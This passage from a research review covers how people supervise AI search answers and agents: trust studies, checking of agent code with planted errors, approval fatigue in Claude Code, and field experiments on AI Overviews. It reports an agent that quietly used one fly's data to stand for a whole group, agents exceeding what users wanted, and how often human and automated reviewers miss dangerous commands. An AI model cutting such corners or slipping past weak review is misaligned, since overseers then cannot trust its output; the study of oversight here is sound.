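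Some people distrust AI before they have seen any of its answers. In written comments, 31 participants said they distrusted chatbots by default and 19 said they trusted them by default. Participants who first saw a wrong answer did not agree with the chatbot significantly more or less often than those who first saw a right one. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2024), in which some people hesitated to accept an AI model's predictions even though the model was substantially more accurate than humans. Explanations of the predictions did not overcome this reluctance.

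Li and Aral isolated the effect of the AI label by presenting identical text as either an AI answer or an ordinary search result. People were less willing to share the text with a friend when they thought an AI system had written it. They also trusted it slightly less, but that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. Because the text was identical, faults in it cannot explain why people were less willing to share it. Their reluctance could be a sensible response to AI systems' general record, but it would then penalize good answers as much as bad ones.

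A warning about a specific claim can be more useful than a label on the whole answer. For another group, Li and Aral coloured passages orange if they had found conflicting evidence online, and in some answers they also coloured well-supported passages green. The highlighting reduced trust, and the reduction was much greater when only the doubtful passages were coloured. But participants rated each answer as a whole, so the experiment cannot show whether they doubted only the orange passages or also trusted the rest of the answer less.

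### Web search and a second AI

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more AI pages, such as other chatbots and search engines' AI summaries, gave more accurate answers overall. Visits to ordinary web pages made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that consulting another AI tool could be an alternative way to verify an answer, though their further analysis gives reasons for caution.

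The researchers tested whether the benefit came from differences between people or between questions. Participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer. But participants were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. If the second AI had corrected their mistakes, one would expect them to do better on those questions. This suggests that people who consult several AI tools differ in some other way, perhaps because they are more persistent or write better queries. The analysis controlled for knowledge of AI terms, but that is a crude measure of skill. Participants may also have turned to another AI mainly on the questions they found hardest, which would hide a real benefit.

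The benefit was also concentrated in cases where oversight was least needed. Using more AI sources was associated with greater accuracy when the chatbot was right, but not clearly when it was wrong. A second AI may have reduced underreliance by reassuring people who doubted a correct answer. That is useful, but there is little evidence that a second AI helped anyone catch an error.

A second AI, even one from a different company, can miss an error and easily repeat it because it has read the same pages as the first. Yazan and colleagues attribute many of the errors that chatbots and AI summaries made on their questions to the web itself. One question concerned a $5 billion fund, and both kinds of tool confused it with similar investments by several firms, none of which matched it exactly. On the mirror question, some sources say that elephants came first, but AI summaries sometimes name magpies,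 an error that the researchers trace to Wikipedia and Reddit posts.

Agreement between them then means less than it appears to. Suppose one AI is right half the time and a second picks the right one of four options 70% of the time. If the second AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it will repeat a wrong answer from the first 10% of the time. When the two agree, the probability that the answer is right is 70 ÷ (70 + 10), or 88%. If the second AI's mistakes always match the first's, it will repeat a wrong answer 30% of the time, and the probability drops to 70%. The user can't tell from the agreement which case applies.

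The experiment cannot show how independent the second AI was, because the extension recorded the addresses of pages but not their content. Some participants may have got their second opinion from ChatGPT, whose developer also made the model behind the experiment's chatbot. Others may have received a correct answer and ignored it.

Several things could also explain why web search did not help. The researchers had taken the wrong options from common search results, so a quick search would often turn up a page that supported one of them. Participants had already seen the chatbot's answer, and many said they looked for agreement between sources. Someone who has just read "elephants" might stop at the first page that mentions elephants. In addition, 82 people searched out of habit on every question, easy or hard, which leaves little variation from which to estimate a benefit.

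Web search seems to have been more useful in Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, where it reduced blind agreement and raised accuracy. For a smaller study, *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, Huang and Hong asked 15 people in their twenties to validate ChatGPT's answers with and without Google results. Participants recognized about 70% of the wrong answers. Seeing the search results did not consistently improve their accuracy, but it did make them view ChatGPT's answers more favourably. Recognizing a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one, which may partly explain why these participants appear so much more successful than those in the larger experiment.

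These mixed results do not settle whether a person should follow up an AI answer with a search engine or another AI. Participants in the larger experiment chose their own sources, so the groups using each kind already differed. A better test would randomly assign people to consult a second AI, search the web or do neither, and would record the information they got from each source. It would also need both questions on which the two AI systems tend to make the same mistakes and questions on which they do not, because researchers can measure how often people take a repeated error for confirmation only when the systems share a mistake.

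## Studies of people supervising AI agents at work

Studies of programming provide the best evidence on how people supervise AI agents, including the clearest figures on how often people catch an agent's errors. Many programmers already hand whole tasks to agents, and their tools record what the programmers do next. Researchers can also plant an error in code and run the code afterwards to see whether anyone has fixed it, but there is no test that simple for a research report. Some of the figures from programming apply to search better than others.

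### Errors that pass the tests

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 regular AI users when they accept AI's work without checking it. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Another said that discovering a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it". The interviews suggested that people start checking again when something visibly goes wrong, so the researchers designed an experiment to compare visible failures with silent errors.

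In the experiment, 36 people who knew at least basic Python had an agent write six short pieces of code, such as one that worked out what each member of a club owed. The tasks were split into two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, contained a silent error but passed the supplied tests on another, and failed the tests on the third, where a comment pointed out the problem. The instructions warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done.

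Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent errors in the first round and 51.4% in the second. The researchers traced how far each person got in checking.

| What the participant did | Round one (36 tasks) | Round two (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the supplied tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the error | 42% | 57% |
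| Recognized the error from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the error, by this or another route | 28% | 51% |

Almost everyone did some checking, but much of it had little chance of exposing the error. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should then be zero. In five tasks, people produced evidence that could expose the error but did not see what it meant.

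Participants improved in the second round by checking better, since they made extra checks on about the same share of tasks. But they had just learned how their earlier work had turned out, which users of agents often don't. One participant who had failed a task reported now suspecting "a trap in the questions". The first round is probably the better guide to ordinary work, although people might check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. The rates also depend heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Participants resolved 75% of the errors in the billing task but only 8% in a task about overlapping class times.

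Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether a silent error remained. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which one did (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 participants who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A manager would therefore learn more by asking "Did you check this more carefully than usual?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

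Tasks in which people resolved an error took an average of 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes for tasks in which they missed one. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the error, so the difference does not prove that five more minutes of checking would have helped the people who missed errors. People who resolved errors also spent a larger share of their time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the two groups.

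Programming skill mattered more than practice with agents. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did. Similarly, doctors' skill in the specific judgment they were making seemed to protect them from a machine's errors.

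Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. If this is right, people stop being more careful after a single success, so visible failures would rarely keep them alert to the errors of an agent that usually succeeds. But the same six people did those 11 tasks, so a few weaker programmers could explain much of the difference. The researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent errors whether or not they had already seen a visible failure in that round.

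### Requests for approval

In that experiment, people reviewed the agent's work after it was done. An agent can instead ask for permission before each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long did this by default before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests. The company calls the problem "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

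A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because if 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97. Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests they should have refused, and Anthropic commissioned a controlled study in which this was known. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, whom a chart caption on Anthropic's page describes as developers, to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

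The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automated reviewer, an AI model that judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it would have let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the automated reviewer alone.

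Fatigue explains only part of this result. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a fall that resembles the vigilance decrement. But even early on, about five in six testers approved the command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may be the ones who click fastest. Many testers may have approved the request just so they could continue working.

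Anthropic has a commercial interest in these numbers. It published them to justify making automated review the default, and in the same post it tells business customers that users of the feature submit about 25% more code. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose by approving. The post also doesn't report how often they refused harmless requests, so the study measures only part of meaningful oversight. Among real sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their type of review, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

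In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. He also points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden malicious instructions. Anthropic was more cautious in its first post. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The study of paid testers suggests that few people are that careful, but it cannot show how a specialist would behave with her own database at risk.

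Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user has thought of something to add, so the 39% figure does not measure how often users catch errors. Still, users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns a decision on which they probably have an opinion. Anthropic found a similar division of labor in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made most of the planning decisions, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to carry them out.

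Frequent approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. In its August post, Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that long use of agents weakens people's attention, judgment and skill, which Mitchell and colleagues summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". This could also make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and use it in training. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favor such output, which will then get even less scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed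 it.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize partway through a plan of many steps. This argument is stronger for an agent that can delete files than for one that writes a report, because a report can usually wait until the user has time to review it. For search, a better reply is that people adapt only to the mistakes they discover, as with ranked results.

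*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of Claude Code users that Anthropic published in February 2026, found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between messages from the user.) One might expect the reverse if using agents wore down people's ability to supervise them. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble.

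The higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean more supervision. A user who must approve every step can also stop the agent by refusing a request, but one who has turned the requests off can only interrupt. Suppose a new user gets five requests per turn and refuses 3% of them. She will refuse at least one request in about 14% of turns and interrupt another 5%. The experienced user, who interrupts 9% of turns and has no requests to refuse, would step in about half as often.

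Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that the default settings required manual approval, so some users may just have changed them to suit their preferences. People who complete 750 sessions may always have differed from those who give up after ten. And a user might interrupt the agent to add something she forgot to mention, rather than to correct a mistake.

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so the decline does not prove that staff neglected oversight. Both this decline and the rise among outside users could reflect good or bad supervision, depending on how many errors the agent made and which of them people caught.

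The interruption data are therefore evidence against the idea that people stop engaging with agents, but they don't test the claim about lost ability. Dissanayake and colleagues come a little closer to testing it. If using agents seriously damaged people's judgment, frequent users should have missed more silent errors, but there was no sign that they did. However, the experiment was small and compared different people at one time. The paid testers' decline over a session is evidence of lapsing attention, which a break might restore, rather than lost skill.

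Live supervision also depends on the agent. In the same February study, Claude Code stopped to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Such questions could help a user who has been doing something else, but only if they concern the step that is going wrong.

### Three ways to supervise an agent in a biology laboratory

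Log data show how often people step in, but not what they need to know to do it well. Passi and Singh (2026) studied that question in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents, including Claude Code, performed ordinary research tasks. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent.

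One task used video data on fruit flies recorded while a light turned on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed in each condition and then average across the flies. Its results fell within the accepted range, so anyone who checked only the output would have accepted them. When the team audited the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. Catching this error required a record of what the agent had done and a scientist who knew why the individual flies mattered.

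Records of agents' work can be hard to use. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that answered a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at an average speed. An audit done after the agents finish can correct the answer, but it is too late to prevent anything they did along the way.

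The lead researcher on the project monitored the work with a simple graph. The task was to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on the graph did not, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis, without reading the agent's log. But some errors would not show on the graph. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the graph will still look plausible.

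Passi and Singh use this case to explain what live monitoring requires, but the team examined results after its agents had run instead of watching them continuously. The case is a good argument for showing people a few telling signs instead of a complete log. Neither the case nor Anthropic's figures on interruptions show that someone watching live would catch more errors than someone checking at the end.

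The team's third method was steering, which means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. They debated how detailed the prompt should be. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the agent to choose a method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, notes on the files and ready-made code. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. The project's supervisor worried that a very detailed prompt would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success would be weak evidence of its competence.

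A detailed prompt has a different drawback for ordinary users, who must foresee the mistakes they want to prevent and save little work by delegating if they have to spell out every step. A scientist who has never seen an agent substitute one fly for a group might not think to forbid it. These cases come from one laboratory and can't establish how common such mistakes are, but they show how much expert knowledge each kind of supervision takes.

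### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

Someone without that knowledge might try to make up for it with research. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 British freelancers, and is the closest of these studies to AI search. Over several weeks, each participant answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

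GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants answered 73% or 74% correctly, depending on their group, so they would have done at least as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without looking anything up.

On average, the research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so the evidence had some influence on them. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

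Failing to find contrary evidence can be a good reason to become more confident, but it does not justify the rise in participants' average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a person starts out 75% confident, and her research would expose 40% of wrong answers and never cast doubt on a right one. If she finds nothing, she should become about 83% confident. When the answer is wrong, she will find nothing 60% of the time, and otherwise her confidence should drop to zero, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. The rise suggests that participants overestimated how likely their research was to expose an error, or gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the AI.

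Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports what one already believes. But the experiment did not include people who researched the questions without first seeing GPT-4's answer. They might also have made mistakes, because surgery and evidence law are hard for beginners and the web can mislead them. Participants' prior belief in the AI's competence probably contributed, since several mentioned it, but the experiment cannot show how much.

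Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer, but these did not improve accuracy. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right one. A person who follows an AI's advice on how to check its work may therefore put effort into checks that don't reveal its mistakes, as the programmers did.

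Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who talked with a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, people who reached the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who got it wrong. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy would raise their scores even if they detected none of the model's errors, but it would stop helping once the model knew everything they did. The message counts only weakly support this explanation, because people naturally talk longer about harder questions.

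### From programs to research reports

The gap between confidence and detection probably applies to AI search too, because Recchia and colleagues found something similar among people doing actual research. The distinction between checking and useful checking should also apply. Confirming that a link works is like running the supplied tests, while looking for the Japanese figure of 69% on the cited page is like entering a refund.

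The detection rates apply less well to searches. Finding a number on a page is easier than finding a mistake in a program's logic, so people who open a citation may catch more than 28% of misreported figures. Judging the choice of sources is harder than judging code in one way, because a user who asks about smartphone adoption has no list of the surveys a good report should include. The participants in the programming experiment had written requirements, and each silent error violated one of them.

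Approval requests also play a smaller part in search. An agent asks before changing a file because the change might do damage, but reading a web page usually does none. A designer could still require the user to approve each source, though experience with Claude Code suggests that people would soon approve these requests without checking them. They might give more thought to the search plan, where they could say what "adoption" should mean before the agent had read anything. Anthropic's figures show that users often reject plans, but they don't show whether the plans users eventually approve are better.

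## Field experiments, browsing records and surveys

People in a laboratory usually know that the researchers want them to judge an answer. Someone who asks Google a question at home has no such task, and may open a source, ignore it or close the page without thinking about the answer. Browsing records of what people do often differ from surveys of what they think they do, and neither directly measures whether anyone caught an error.

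### Summaries hidden at random

The best field evidence concerns AI Overviews, the summaries Google places on many of its results pages. Simply comparing pages with and without a summary would be misleading, because Google summarizes some kinds of question more than others, and the kind of question also affects whether people click a link. Whether or not there is a summary, someone who types the name of her bank will nearly always click a link, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may not.

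Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by changing the page. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers to install a browser extension, a program that can record and alter what a browser displays. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. The remaining 295 had their searches sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search page.

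Random assignment means that the first two groups should have differed only by chance before the experiment began. The extension recorded when Google supplied a summary, even if it then hid it, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search in both groups. When Google supplied no summary, the groups clicked at nearly the same rate (0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search), which suggests that neither group was simply keener to click. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure, so they are unlikely to have clicked to please the researchers.

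PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes the results in the paper's June revision, which covers 68,089 searches. Google supplied a summary for about 41% of them. On those searches, showing the summary reduced non-advertising clicks to outside websites from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, or by 39.8%. The share of searches that led to no such click rose from 54% to 73%, a relative increase of 34.5%. In an earlier draft, people who saw the summaries made about 16 clicks each over two weeks on searches that produced a summary, compared with about 24 for people whose summaries were hidden. Both groups made about the same number of searches.

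More than half of these searches would have ended without a click even without the summary. People therefore already had a habit of leaving sources unopened, and AI summaries have strengthened it.

Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference in how long people spent on a page, how often they went back to the results, or how often they left within ten seconds. The lost visits therefore seem to have been about as engaged as the rest. Google has argued that the visits that disappear are mostly low in value, but in that case the remaining visits should have been longer on average. The loss was concentrated in informational searches, where a source has the most to add. For searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, the effect was too small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

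People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied with Google, and did not rate its information as better or easier to find. In Seufert's interview with the two researchers, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal acknowledged that people might forget a small convenience by the time they answered a survey two weeks later. The survey also didn't test whether people had found correct answers. A user could be as satisfied with a wrong answer from a summary as with a right one from a summary or a website.

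The participants came from Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for money. The extension did not record searches on phones. Grants arranged by the Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works, paid for the research. When the researchers swapped the two groups' pages after two weeks, they got consistent results, so the effect does not seem to have been a brief reaction to something new.

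Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, by contrast, reports that total clicks on ordinary results are relatively stable from year to year and that people are happier with search. Total clicks could stay stable even if people click less when they see a summary, as long as they search more. However, Agarwal and Sen found no sign that the summaries themselves lead people to search more.

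### A week in AI Mode

The 295 people whose searches went to AI Mode clicked even less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people with normal pages. These averages include searches that would not have produced a summary. The AI Mode group's satisfaction was also more than a point lower on a five-point scale, and many removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed to the end were probably more tolerant of AI Mode, so Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory.

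Stephanie Wang, Jeffrey Gleason, Yakov Bart, Christo Wilson and Danaé Metaxa tested AI Mode more directly in a second experiment (Lazuk, 2026, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*). According to Search Engine Journal, the researchers, from the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University, enrolled 1,444 people, tracked the searches of 1,100 for a week and surveyed 956 of them afterwards. They randomly assigned people to use normal Google, AI Mode or a version of Google without AI.

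In the AI Mode condition, 94.7% of searches reached AI Mode as intended, and people clicked through to websites substantially less often. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, a German article that apparently describes the same experiment, reports a drop of 18.8 percentage points.

The condition without AI partly failed. The extension hid 90% of the AI Overviews on the first day, but Google then changed the code of its pages and the success rate fell to zero. Over the whole experiment, the extension hid only 51.1%. Clicks still rose in this group, and hiding every summary would presumably have raised them more, perhaps about twice as much if the effect is proportional to the share hidden. The failure matters more for the finding that removing AI made no detectable difference to people's opinion of Google. A group that still saw about half of the summaries is a poor test of whether people miss them.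 Agarwal and Sen's experiment is better evidence on that point because its extension kept working.

AI Mode reduced both people's trust in Google search and their clicks, which suggests that distrust doesn't reliably lead people to check sources. But more people in the AI Mode group also used a competing search engine, such as Bing or DuckDuckGo. Some may have wanted a second opinion and others a page they preferred, and the published accounts don't distinguish between the two.

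### Clicks on the links inside a summary

A fall in total clicks does not show how often people open the sources a summary cites. The earliest good figures come from the Pew Research Center, a non-profit. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, when about 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. The table shows what people did first after visiting a results page. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others.

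| Next action | Page with a summary | Page without a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another site | About 65% | About 69% |

The differences in clicking and in ending the session remained after the researchers adjusted for search wording and differences between individuals. The researchers make no claim about cause, because summaries were not randomly assigned to searches. Google dismissed Pew's work as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The later experiments support Pew's view that people click less when there is a summary, though they can't confirm Pew's exact figures.

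Pew's 1% figure is probably a little too low. Pew collected the results pages in April, weeks after people had seen them, so the summaries may have cited different sources by then. Pew also recorded only the first three sources in each summary. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside summaries received about 8% of all clicks in their experiment. That is a share of clicks, while Pew's figure is a share of page visits, so the two are closer than they look. The 8% works out to about three clicks on cited sources per hundred summaries if "all clicks" means clicks on pages with a summary, or about ten if it also includes clicks on pages without one.

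The page design may discourage people from opening these links. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may not display any sources until the user taps "Show more". Someone who never taps it doesn't know which sources there are, so she has not decided against checking a particular one.

Habits may also be changing. AdExchanger cites figures from Semrush, which sells search data, on search terms that produce AI Overviews. The share of these searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45% to 38% between January and October 2025. People may have learned to look past the summaries. Google may also have started to summarize more of the searches that normally lead to a click, which would lower the figure without any change in behaviour.

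Readers can also check an AI answer by searching themselves. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* describes research from Bocconi University on American households that gained access to ChatGPT's search feature. Their use of traditional search engines fell by an average of 9.4%, or about three searches a week, compared with similar households that had not used ChatGPT or Claude. Households that adopt AI may differ from those that don't, and the decline was smaller, at 4.9%, in a comparison between ChatGPT users who got the feature at different times. Both declines grew over 20 weeks. The figures include searches of every kind, so we can't tell from them whether people gave up searches that would have exposed an error.

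### What people say they would do

*Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Ipsos of a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom. The survey was part of a study by the AOP, a trade association of online publishers, whose members lose money when readers stay on the AI's page. Among ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode.

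These are statements of intention, and the browsing records suggest that they are far too high. Even ten clicks per hundred summaries would be well below 34%. The populations, dates and questions differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not measure the gap. A survey question about links also makes people think about links, which they may not do when looking up a museum's opening hours.

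The survey's ranking of the products also differs from that of the experiments. Respondents said they were slightly more willing to click in AI Mode than on a page with an AI Overview, but in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Mode produced the fewest clicks. This may be partly because the survey asked about media links, while the experiment counted clicks on links to any outside website, and a normal results page has many more of these links. Still, a designer who relied on the survey might conclude that AI Mode encourages people to visit sources, when the experiments suggest the opposite.

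About a third of users felt no need to click if they completely distrusted the source, and about the same share felt no need if they completely trusted it. The first group may see no point in opening a page they would not believe, while the second seems to accept the answer because it cites a publisher they know. Citations can therefore reassure people who don't open them, as the experiments on AI answers also found.

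Regular users of AI Mode seemed more willing to stop at its answer. Almost 40% of daily users said they finished their search there, compared with about a quarter of those who used it once a month. Reeves concludes that people become complacent as they get used to AI Mode. That is possible, but people who find AI Mode sufficient are also more likely to become daily users, and a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

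At work, where mistakes may matter more, the evidence on how people check AI answers also relies on self-reports. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI in their jobs. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells AI tools to offices, although the finding is not favorable to such tools. The main weakness is that people were describing their own thinking. They may not remember that there was anything to think about when they accepted a fluent answer, and those who pride themselves on their judgment may remember checking more carefully than they did.

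### Distrust and unopened links

Surveys and browsing records usually cover different people, so they cannot show whether those who distrust AI behave differently. Agarwal and Sen's experiment can, because participants rated their trust in AI-generated information before being assigned to groups. The average rating was about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Hiding the summaries raised clicks by 0.19 per search among participants who answered 3 or less and by 0.27 among those who answered 4 or 5, a difference that chance could explain.

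People who did not particularly trust AI therefore let its summaries replace many visits to websites. When summaries were visible, people who said they trusted AI more clicked about 0.10 fewer times per search than the others, but this difference almost disappeared when summaries were hidden. Trust seems to affect how people use summaries, though less trusting people still behave much like everyone else.

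This may be sensible if little depends on the answer. Suppose a summary is wrong 10% of the time, and opening a source would expose half of the errors but take a minute that the reader values at 30 cents. Checking is then worthwhile only if a mistake would cost her more than $6. For many everyday questions, it would cost less. But none of these studies recorded what people had at stake, so they cannot show whether people click more when a mistake would be expensive.

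Prior knowledge is another innocent explanation. A reader who half remembers an answer may need only a reminder, and she can reject a summary that contradicts what she knows. But Yazan and colleagues' experiment suggests that familiarity is an unreliable guide.

The field experiments give the most support to effort and page layout as explanations for whether people visit sources. AI Overviews reduced clicks when they were at the top of the page and had no measurable effect lower down. Google didn't place the summaries at random, so the searches may have differed in other ways. Stronger evidence comes from people whose summaries were removed. They visited more websites without noticing any change, so it is very unlikely that they consciously decided to start consulting sources. They seem to have used whatever was at the top of the page, as the experiments with altered search rankings would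 predict.

Trust probably accounts for part of the behaviour, since the more trusting participants clicked less when there was a summary. The experiment did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so it is unclear whether that trust was misplaced. If effort and layout matter most, telling people that AI makes mistakes will not change much, because many of them already believe it.

### What a click can prove

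The 39.8% fall in clicks is not a measure of how much checking fell. People open websites mainly to get an answer when the results page has no summary, but once a summary has given them an answer, they can open a website to check it. Most of the lost visits would probably have been to get an answer, and nobody knows how many people would have used them to test a claim. Readers still lost something, because a page may give the date of a figure, how it was measured or a reason to doubt it, and they would have seen these details without intending to check anything.

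An unopened link also doesn't prove that the reader believed a false claim. The summary may have been right, or if it was wrong, she may have ignored it, recognized the mistake or looked elsewhere. In Pew's records, about two-thirds of visits to pages with a summary ended with the user searching Google again or going to a site that the page did not list. Some of those users may have been checking the summary against independent evidence, while others were starting an unrelated task.

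A click is equally ambiguous, since the reader may have wanted to buy something, see a picture or read more about a claim she had already accepted. Agarwal and Sen counted visits of less than ten seconds as quick departures. An average adult reads about 40 words in that time. Even a long visit does not prove that the reader checked usefully, since people who opened more web pages in Yazan and colleagues' experiment were not measurably more accurate.

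Click rates can still set an upper limit on how many errors readers catch by opening the links in a summary. Suppose that people open links equally often for right and wrong summaries, which is likely if the wrong ones look just as convincing. At Pew's rate, readers would open a cited source for one wrong summary in a hundred. At ten clicks per hundred summaries, the highest reading of Agarwal and Sen's figure, they would leave the cited sources unopened for at least nine wrong summaries in ten, and would have to catch any errors in those some other way.

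## Audits of AI search and cases of unchecked sources

If people don't open most of a summary's sources, the number of errors they miss depends largely on how many the summary contains. Researchers estimate that number by comparing the claims in AI answers with the cited pages. Court cases and official corrections add examples of errors that professionals missed.

### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

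*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covers 55,393 trending searches run on Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers, from Washington University in St. Louis, used a language model to divide the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

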